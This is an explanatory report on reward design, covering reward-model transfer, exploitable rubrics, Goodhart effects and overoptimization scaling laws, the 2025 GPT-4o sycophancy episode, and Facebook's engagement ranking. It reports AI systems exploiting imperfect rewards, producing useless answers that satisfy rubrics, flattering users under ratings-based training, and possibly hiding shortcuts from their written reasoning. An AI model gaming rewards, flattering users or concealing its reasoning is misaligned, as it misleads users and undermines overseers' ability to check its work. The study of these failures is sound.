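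*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes an easier way to design rewards. Designers write a separate reward for each of several training environments, and a program infers a single true reward that explains them all. The inference assumes that each written reward depends only on the true reward and its own environment, which would be false if a designer made the same mistake every time.

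Both methods require a record of the environments for which the designers wrote the rewards. Without that record, a team that inherits a reward function cannot tell which weights the designer chose carefully and which never mattered.

### Robot rewards in unfamiliar scenes

A real robot's reward often has to come from camera images, because nobody can supply the exact position of every object. One approach uses a vision-language model, which compares an image with a written goal such as "open the drawer". In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) trained such models on 132 expert demonstrations of simulated tasks. They held out three tasks for testing: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door.

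The test used 10,000 pairs of moments from random and clumsy attempts at each of these tasks, and the reward model had to pick the moment in each pair with the higher true reward. Before the extra training, the model was right 46.85% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The best of six training methods raised this to 68.88%, so some of what the model learned carried over to tasks it had never seen.

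The researchers also checked whether the reward rose as an expert made progress. With images from three cameras combined, the best method's correlation with progress was 95% for the button and 90% for the drawer, but only 7% for the door. None of the other methods exceeded 15% for the door. The same method had scored 65% for the door on the pairs test, so a reward can rank random moments better than chance and yet give little guidance through a task with several stages. The researchers did not train a robot with these rewards, so their results don't show how many failures the weak guidance would cause.

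In *RoboScape-R*, Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied rewards for a robot arm that moves objects on a table. Their simulator had 80 scenes, made from 20 objects, two containers and two tables, and they kept a fifth of them for testing. One reward used rules based on object positions taken directly from the simulator. Another came from a small network trained to imitate those rules from images.

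The team plotted the rule-based reward and the network's reward during one successful attempt in an unseen scene. The rule-based reward still worked because it didn't depend on what the objects looked like, but the network's reward was meaningless. One attempt shows that this failure can happen, but not how often.

Tang and colleagues proposed a different reward based on a world model, which predicts what the camera will see next. The world model generates a picture of the completed task, and the robot earns more reward the more closely its view resembles that picture, plus a bonus when the world model predicts that the task is finished. The table gives the success rates of one robot-control model in unseen scenes.

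| Task | Trained in the simulator with rules | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 54.5% | 84.1% |
| Push | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Pull | 39.6% | 85.8% |
| Move to a target | 41.5% | 82.1% |

In familiar scenes, both versions succeeded at least 89% of the time on every task. The large gap in unseen scenes can't be due to the reward alone, because the rules still gave correct rewards there. The robot trained in the world model had also practised in more environments, which Tang and colleagues credit for much of the improvement. A reward can still be correct in a new environment when the behaviour learned from it doesn't transfer, so the two need separate tests.

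### Reward models on new subjects

A language reward model can also learn signs of quality that hold only for the answers it was trained on. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens as generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing one, learn new subjects. The table shows how often a model with seven billion parameters chose the right answer on RewardBench, a standard collection of paired answers. Each row adds a subject to the training data.

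| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.89% | 86.58% | 86.79% |
| Mathematics | 68.92% | 96.42% | 91.57% |
| Mathematics and code | 67.97% | 93.96% | 93.39% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.16% | 92.62% | 93.80% |

Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on code by almost five points and lowered accuracy on safety by about three. This makes sense because judging a proof or a program means checking whether each step works, while judging a reply to a dangerous request depends on what the user intends and whether a refusal is appropriate. A developer who tested the mathematics model only on code would have concluded that it transferred well.

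Adding safety data restored the safety score, but accuracy on mathematics ended almost four points below its peak. Su and colleagues blame interference between subjects, since a change that improves the model's judgement on one can worsen it on another. They also blame the training reward, which depends only on the final choice, so a lucky critique earns as much as a sound one. Code and safety were at a further disadvantage because mathematics produced 63% of the text in training and so had the most influence on the model. In a separate experiment, correcting for this imbalance improved accuracy by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and left mathematics almost unchanged.

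That experiment used the team's own method, which trains a specialist judge for each subject and then trains a single model to imitate them all. Scores differed only slightly on ordinary chat, which the training data didn't cover. The untrained model scored 59.43%, the model trained on mixed data 58.14% and the model that imitated specialists 60.98%. On creative writing, the team's method was ahead by 5.3 points on one test and behind by 2.8 on another. Broader training therefore doesn't guarantee better judgement on a subject outside the training data.

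The move from short answers to long, factual ones can be harder. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing reward models on pairs of long answers to questions about science, medicine and topics from Wikipedia. For each question, a language model wrote one answer with access to a relevant document and one without, and the researchers labelled the first as better. The reward models' average agreement with these labels was between 49% and 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

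One of those models rose from 54% to 68% after further training on 27,000 new pairs. A new judge that could search for evidence reached 91%. This judge did about as well as the best existing model on two outside benchmarks, so learning to judge long answers did not noticeably worsen its judgement elsewhere.

The labels make the original failure harder to interpret. Nobody with medical training decided which answers were better, and three of the four general-purpose chat models that Hu and colleagues tried preferred the answers labelled worse. One agreed with the labels only 33% of the time. Random guessing would score about 50%, so this suggests that the chat model and the labels favoured different qualities. The new judge may also have learned to recognise answers written from a document, which would help on this test but not necessarily with real users.

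Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) report more favourable transfer in *MemReward*. Their system predicts whether an answer is correct by linking its question to similar questions whose answers someone has already checked. They used true rewards for 20% of the training questions and predicted rewards for the rest. A language model trained on the 20% alone averaged 77.36% in mathematics, and adding rewards from a predictor trained only on general question-answering raised this to 80.79%. A predictor trained only on mathematics raised the question-answering average from 73.95% to 76.80%.

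Another of their experiments suggests that the gains from moving a predictor to a new subject may not come entirely from correct predictions. For a smaller language model, predicted rewards had improved the average score on ten benchmarks by 5.38 points. When the researchers reversed each prediction with a probability of 50%, making the predictions no better than coin tosses, the score fell by only 1.01 points. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the predictions being right.

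Rewards that were usually wrong seriously harmed performance. Reversing 70% of the predictions lowered it by 10 points, and reversing 90% lowered it by 21. A reward that is uninformative on a new subject may do a language model little harm, but one that consistently favours bad answers trains it to produce them.

### From checkable answers to judgement

A program can check whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, but discharge letters and market reports have no answer key, so a lab that wants to train a model on such tasks needs another reward. One option is to have a language model judge the answers, and to improve its judgement on tasks where the right answer is known. The Chinese lab Moonshot did this with Kimi K2, released in 2025. The model compared its own answers to open-ended requests using written criteria, and Moonshot used results from checkable tasks to keep correcting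 its judgement.

The approach depends on skill at judging proofs and programs carrying over to essays and advice. Su and colleagues found that such skill can carry over to one subject and get worse on another. Strong performance by the finished model wouldn't prove that the skill carried over, because many other parts of its training contribute to that performance. A direct test would compare the judge with human experts on open-ended answers, before and after its training on checkable tasks.

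Luo and colleagues extended their predictor to rewards from an AI judge and from human preferences, again using true rewards for only 20% of the questions. On a test of truthful and informative answers, scored by the AI judge, predicted rewards raised the result from 36.73% to 39.59%, while true rewards for every question gave 44.90%. On human preferences between chatbot answers, predicted rewards raised the result from 57.33% to 59.00%, while true rewards for every question gave 63.00%. In each case, the predictor closed about a third of the gap between the starting result and the result with all true rewards. These experiments show that the predictor can imitate such a judge to some extent, but they don't show that the judge is right.

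Many labs now use rubrics, which are weighted lists of points an answer should include and errors it should avoid. Rubrics written by a model can be easy to exploit. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 99% of the rubrics their models generated had exploitable weaknesses. For example, an answer could earn credit for mentioning an expected topic without giving any useful facts about it.

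Their system tries to exploit each rubric before using it for training. A model writes an answer that satisfies as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. It also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. Unless the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher, the system revises the rubric, adding only criteria that favour the honest answer. After at most two revisions, the task goes into training even if the useless answer still wins.

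A 27-billion-parameter model was trained on medical tasks generated this way, then tested without further training on medicine and other professions. The last two columns show how many points it gained on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Test | Score before training | Gain with unrepaired rubrics | Gain with repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, the type of task it trained for | 37.4 | 1.8 | 14.2 |
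| Medicine, a separate set of hard tasks | 14.3 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Finance and law | 18.9 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Chemistry, physics, finance and consulting | 34.5 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

This is a good result for transfer. The comparison with unrepaired rubrics makes it more convincing because both versions trained on tasks generated from the same description. Experts wrote the rubrics for all four tests, so the model was not just meeting criteria that another model had invented. The finance and law test had 550 tasks, but the last test had only ten in each of its four fields, so its 13.2-point gain in chemistry is much less certain.

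The model trained with medical rubrics was tested in other professions using each profession's own criteria. The experiment therefore shows that medical training taught the model something useful in other fields, perhaps to give specific facts instead of naming topics, but not that medical rubrics can be used to distinguish good legal answers from bad ones.

The evidence for the repaired rubrics themselves is mixed. Repair reduces the room for over-optimisation but does not eliminate it. In the experiments with a smaller model, the average lead of a useless answer over an honest one fell from 0.43 to 0.01. But useless answers still beat most of the repaired rubrics, and after the first repair during training, the system found a new weakness in 247 of 293 cases.

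The weaknesses also differed between professions. Dai and colleagues sorted 12,147 cases in which a rubric gave the higher score to the answer an AI judge considered worse. In medicine, the most common cause was ambiguous wording, at 35%, and another 10% of cases involved invented citations. In finance and law, the most common cause was the lack of a criterion penalising a wrong or harmful statement, at 39%. In the tests of science, finance and consulting, it was an error in what the rubric counted as the right answer, at 32%. Tightening the wording of rubrics would therefore address the most common fault in medicine but not in the other fields.

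## Evaluation scores and user ratings used as training targets

A rubric that gives credit for naming a topic may grade ordinary answers accurately, because few people write answers that name every topic and explain none of them. Training a model on the same rubric is riskier, because training makes the model produce more of whichever answers score highest, and those may well be answers that name topics without explaining them.

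Goodhart's law, an adage with roots in economics, describes the problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, the adage is too pessimistic, because training on an imperfect score often improves a model for a while before it does harm. Researchers have measured how far the improvement goes.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an error. Quality is either 0 or 1, the error is either −1 or +1, and all four combinations are equally common.

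| True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 | +1 | 2 |

The average score and the average quality are both 0.5, so the reward model is right on average. It also compares answers fairly well, scoring a good answer higher than a bad one three times in four. But a developer who generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score will get an answer with a score of 2 and a quality of only 1. An answer can get the highest score only if the reward model overrates it, so choosing that answer selects for error as well as quality, which researchers call regressional Goodhart.

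Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for its size. Let quality $X$ and error $Z$ be independent of each other, and let each follow a bell curve centred on zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Var means variance, a measure of how widely values spread. If errors vary as much as quality does, only half of a high score reflects quality. The next table assumes that both variances are 1 and that a developer keeps the highest-scoring answer.

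| Answers to choose from | Score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | Quality if the developer could see it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The chosen answer's score overstates its quality by 1.1 points when there are 10 answers to choose from and by 2.3 points when there are 1,000, but the chosen answer still gets better as the number of answers grows. Errors of this kind exaggerate the improvement but can't make the answers worse.

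Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy model will then write far more than anyone wants. The researchers had seen this happen in other experiments.

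Length can mislead in a second way, called causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be long, length will correlate with quality in the data, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. A policy model could also deliberately manipulate the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought the GPT-3 models they tested were too weak for that, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger systems. The warning matters more now because current models are far more capable.

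### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring true quality at every stage of optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with six billion parameters, in place of human judges. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a policy model against each small one. They then used the large model to check whether the answers had really improved.

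They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one that scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the policy model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases they tracked the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new mix of answers has moved from what the starting model would produce. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* sampling it depends only on *n*:

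$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d$ for the square root of this divergence, true quality under best-of-*n* sampling closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $a$ is the initial gain per unit of distance, and $b$ determines how quickly the reward model's faults reduce that gain. Quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

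| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The small reward model's score keeps rising down the table. A developer who looked only at that score would consider the last row the best result, though its answers would be no better than the starting model's.

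Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality declined less under heavy optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A policy model with five times as many parameters gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

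Under reinforcement learning the curve was $d\,(a - b \ln d)$, with different values of $a$ and $b$. Reinforcement learning moved the policy model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a given divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The usual penalty on divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't improve true quality at a given divergence. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

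Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. If developers train a new reward model in each of $k$ rounds, the formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d \ln k$, provided $a$ and $b$ stay constant across rounds. With $b = 0.25$ and $d = 2$, four rounds instead of one would add about 0.7. The new data would correct the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy model has started to give. It wouldn't remove regressional Goodhart, because each new reward model would still make random errors.

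Later work has extended and partly revised the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted their results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without a separate reward model.

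Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Moving further from the starting model helps until $K$ reaches about $\ln M$. After that the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks doing harm. Extra data pays off slowly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$ and raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

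They tested the data part of the rule by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. The peak gain followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest reward model, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for the predicted curve. The experiments used best-of-*n* sampling and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, so the rule still needs testing on real training runs and human preferences. If it holds, a developer who borrows a reward model needs to know how many comparisons it was trained on before deciding how hard to optimise against it.

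### What accuracy leaves out

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a test set of paired answers. If errors always followed the bell-curve model, accuracy would be enough, because it would determine how much of any measured gain was real. A reward model with 75% accuracy would have errors as variable as quality, so half of the gain would be real. With 90% accuracy, about 90% of the gain would be real.

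Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how much a policy model improves when optimised against it. They trained ten reward models on the same data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each one in turn as the true standard and measured how much of the possible improvement a policy model achieved when it optimised against the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and this improvement was 0.75 for best-of-*n* sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that accuracy put the reward models in exactly the right order. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce different results. Calibration correlated only weakly with improvement, at 0.17 for best-of-*n* sampling and 0.06 for reinforcement learning.

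The most informative test pairs contained a middling and a poor answer for best-of-*n* sampling, but an excellent and a middling answer for reinforcement learning, probably because reinforcement learning pushes the policy model towards answers near the top of the range. A test set full of easy contrasts between good and terrible answers would reveal little about how the reward model behaves near the top.

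Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy model tends to give three answers to a question, and a reward model ranks them correctly with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. A developer can use these scores to pick the best answer. But reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely according to how far its score exceeds the average, so the policy model learns little from such small differences.

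Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, relate training time to reward variance, the spread of scores across the answers a policy model is likely to give. They prove that the minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum ten times as long. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy model, that a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy far more slowly than one that is almost always wrong. However, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for selecting answers by best-of-*n* sampling.

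In one experiment, researchers took the reward model that served as the true standard and compressed its scores without changing their order. The compressed model was still perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630, although they were right only 59% to 66% of the time on the policy model's own answers. Training with the compressed model improved true quality much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones.

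After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy model's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate but unhelpful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because true quality levels off sooner with an inaccurate reward model and may then fall.

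Reward variance also depends on the policy model, since different policy models give different answers. When Razin and colleagues trained several policy models with four publicly available reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy model to another, which a single ranking of reward models cannot show.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit when they tested their own benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, and covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other skills. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

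The benchmark predicts best-of-*n* results well. When 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from the same policy model on a range of standard tests, their benchmark scores correlated with the test results at 0.87. This is good evidence for a developer who wants a reward model to select finished answers.

Benchmark scores tracked the results of reinforcement learning much less closely. The team trained the policy model Tulu 3 with 17 different reward models. Tulu 3 started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on the same preference data had reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised Tulu 3's average to about 60.3 as well, so a higher score made little difference once a reward model was reasonably good.

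Some of the highest-scoring reward models did far worse because they came from a different lineage, meaning a different starting model. Even reward models built on Meta's own chat model often failed to improve Tulu 3, although Tulu 3 and the chat model both descend from the same base version of Llama 3.1. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in the reinforcement learning also did worse. Razin and colleagues' theory offers one possible explanation, since scores that clearly separate one model's answers may not separate another's.

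Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model with the training recipe of a successful one, instead of reusing the finished model. This removes much of the saving that makes reuse attractive, although a developer who only wants to select among finished answers can still use an existing model.

Most of these experiments relied on automatic judges, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used nine popular reward models to choose training examples for the same chat model, then collected 12,190 user votes in blind comparisons of the resulting models. Five of these models were rated higher than the original chat model. The other four were rated slightly lower, but within the margin of error. A reward model with seven billion parameters clearly beat one from the same family with 20 billion.

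Among these nine reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with users' ratings. Accuracy on a separate set of human votes correlated better with those ratings, especially when the researchers judged each reward model by its weakest categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. The highest correlation they found this way was 0.80, but that figure is likely too high because it is the best result from many measures compared on only nine reward models.

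Newer benchmarks haven't solved the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could tell which of two good answers suited a particular user. The best model was right at most 75.94% of the time in any subject. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of answers produced using the reward models was 0.26 for best-of-*n* sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two older tests of personal preference did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The paper compared only six reward models, so even a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance, although the paper calls its benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy model.

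### Training on user ratings and written reasoning

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings were useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI admitted, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

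Adding user ratings to the main reward can make training favour flattery over candour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from user ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the two rewards are averaged, the candid answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours the flattering answer.

Thumbs ratings are better at finding faults than at defining a good answer. A user can often tell at once that an answer is broken, but may take weeks to discover that an encouraging answer was bad advice. OpenAI conceded in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

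OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't catch the problem. The company had given the update to a small number of users and measured their thumbs ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. At least one of those measures was the same kind of rating that the training now rewarded, so a good result on it was weak evidence that the model had improved. The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because the results were positive, although some experts had raised concerns about the model's style. OpenAI calls such informal expert checks "vibe checks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They may have worked better here because the training had not rewarded the model for pleasing those experts.

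The ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have made the model sycophantic.

A similar problem can arise with a model's written reasoning, which developers can read to see whether the model is taking improper shortcuts. If they penalised every shortcut the model mentions there, the model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them. A drop in mentions would then be poor evidence that the model was behaving better.

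## Ranking and advertising objectives moved to new kinds of content

Social networks, like chatbot developers, use people's reactions as a guide to quality. A network usually applies one ranking objective to all its content, although a comment on a baby photo can mean something very different from a comment on a political post.

### One formula for every post

A feed scores every post with the same weighted sum of predicted actions. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15.

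| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score | Score without the comment term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | 20% | 4% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Calm explanation of a policy | 10% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Angry political post | 5% | 8% | 1.25 | 0.05 |

The angry post comes first because people are likely to comment on it. Many of its comments come from people arguing, while the comments on the photo probably come from friends and relatives. Both kinds of comments are worth 15 points, and more accurate predictions would not change that.

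The platform could drop the comment term for political posts and keep it for everything else. The calm explanation would then rank above the angry post, but its score would fall from 0.25 to 0.10, so it would rank below any holiday photo that scored 0.15.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook began ranking posts by how much "meaningful social interaction" (MSI) they were likely to produce. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a way to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, and expected people to spend less time on the site. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, cites internal and external research that found engaging with friends and family was better for well-being.

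The company also had a commercial reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), drawing on leaked documents, report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that some staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, dates the plan to December 2017, weeks before the announcement.

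Staff measured success in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

By August 2018, internal tests had found that people were spending less time on Facebook, comments were falling more slowly, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. One memo noted that users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. For personal posts, the objective did much of what Facebook had promised. But the feed also carried news and politics, and research on conversations between friends is weak evidence about how to rank those.

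In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Staff later concluded that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured. Publishers and political parties had also noticed which kinds of posts did well. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

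These claims need some caution because they come from leaked memos that outsiders can't check against the data, and because a party has a motive to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the 15 months it covers began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, before the ranking change.

The evidence on the "angry" emoji is a little firmer, because Facebook changed its weight and observed the results. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, all emoji reactions had counted five times as much as a like since 2017. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Reason (2021) objects that much worthwhile news, such as a video of police abuse, also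 makes people angry. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts overall. This is a fair objection to the idea that anger drove Facebook's ranking, but it doesn't show which political posts ranked higher. When Facebook set the weight of "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before, as Nieman Lab (2021) reports from the same leak.

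### Removing terms for politics and health

In the spring of 2020, Facebook made its first large exception for particular subjects by reducing one part of the ranking, "downstream MSI", for civic and health posts. This term promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Facebook made the change because early tests had found that it reduced the spread of false content.

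An exception for a subject works only if software can recognise the subject. Facebook's internal note *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* reports that the company's classifier for civic content missed much of it in many countries at risk of violence, so staff proposed removing the downstream term from all posts there in a month-long trial. They described the effect on misinformation as proven but gave no figure.

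Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change widely. Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing it, wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing, but added, "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." That is a poor test for a correction to MSI, because if quarrels raise MSI, any change that reduces quarrels will look like a loss.

The company later went further. In *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a post updated over several years, Facebook's parent company Meta announced in August 2021 that it was testing less weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. By May 2022, surveyed users in the tests had reported seeing less content that they didn't find valuable, and in July the company applied the change worldwide. Meta's public wording was mild, but a Wall Street Journal investigation, quoted at length in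 Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, found that Facebook had removed those two signals from the ranking of civic posts altogether. People used Facebook less as a result, and the company accepted the decline.

In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board ordered the much blunter measure of pushing posts on "sensitive" topics as far down the feed as possible. Established news publishers lost more views than outlets that users trusted less, complaints about misinformation rose, and people gave less to charity through the site. Facebook had tried the measure in the United States and Canada, and Zuckerberg ended it by late June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*.

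The likely explanation, based on an internal presentation, is that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they already saw but disliked the divisiveness and misinformation in it. If so, the problem was how Facebook chose political posts, and hiding the whole subject removed good posts along with bad ones. Even the milder approach may have reduced publishers' readership. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses nearly a decade of data on users' reactions to news, but the study is observational and Facebook changed many things during the period it covers.

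It isn't clear how Facebook ranks political posts now. Meta announced a new approach to political content in January 2025. In *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, Iyer (2025) asks whether the company will go back to ranking posts by engagement on subjects where it knew this did harm. Iyer, who worked on these problems at Meta for more than four years, couldn't tell from the announcement.

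The default setting for political content has apparently moved towards showing more of it. According to the updates to Stepanov and Gupta's post, in September 2024 users who changed the default could expect to see more political content, but by May 2025 users who turned it off would see less. This doesn't show whether the comment and share terms have returned.

### Facebook's reply and the election experiments

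Facebook's main reply to the leaks was that a ranking change on one platform can't explain why societies are divided. In the 2021 memo, the company pointed out that polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that it has fallen in several countries where social media is popular. This is a good answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the narrower finding by the company's own staff that an objective meant for friends and family promoted bad political posts.

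Experiments during the 2020 US election bear on both claims. Outside academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting users for three months. The changes greatly altered what people saw and how much they engaged, but not their measured political attitudes, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, saw the results as a challenge to the view that resharing drives polarisation. But in one of the experiments, removing reshared posts substantially reduced the political content that people saw from untrustworthy sources (Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies*). The experiments therefore support the leaked memos' claim about reshares and the quality of political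 content, but not the larger claim about attitudes.

These experiments couldn't test the Polish party's complaint. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, note that ranking can also influence people by changing what others post. An experiment that changes only some users' feeds doesn't measure this effect, because publishers and parties keep writing for everyone else.

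### Engagement and what users say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared two versions of the Twitter feed for each of 806 American users. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated the tweets from both sets in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

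The differences in the table are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Rating | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author (all tweets) | +0.47 |
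| Anger expressed by the author (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the user's political opponents or their opponents' hostility in return | +0.24 |
| User's opinion of the opposing side after reading | −0.17 |

Engagement ranking did slightly better than the simple list on tweets overall but worse on political tweets. An average over all tweets would have hidden the worse political result. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they wanted the political tweets the ranking chose.

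The researchers then tried ranking by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty they had collected. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same, apparently because people don't mind insults aimed at their opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side.

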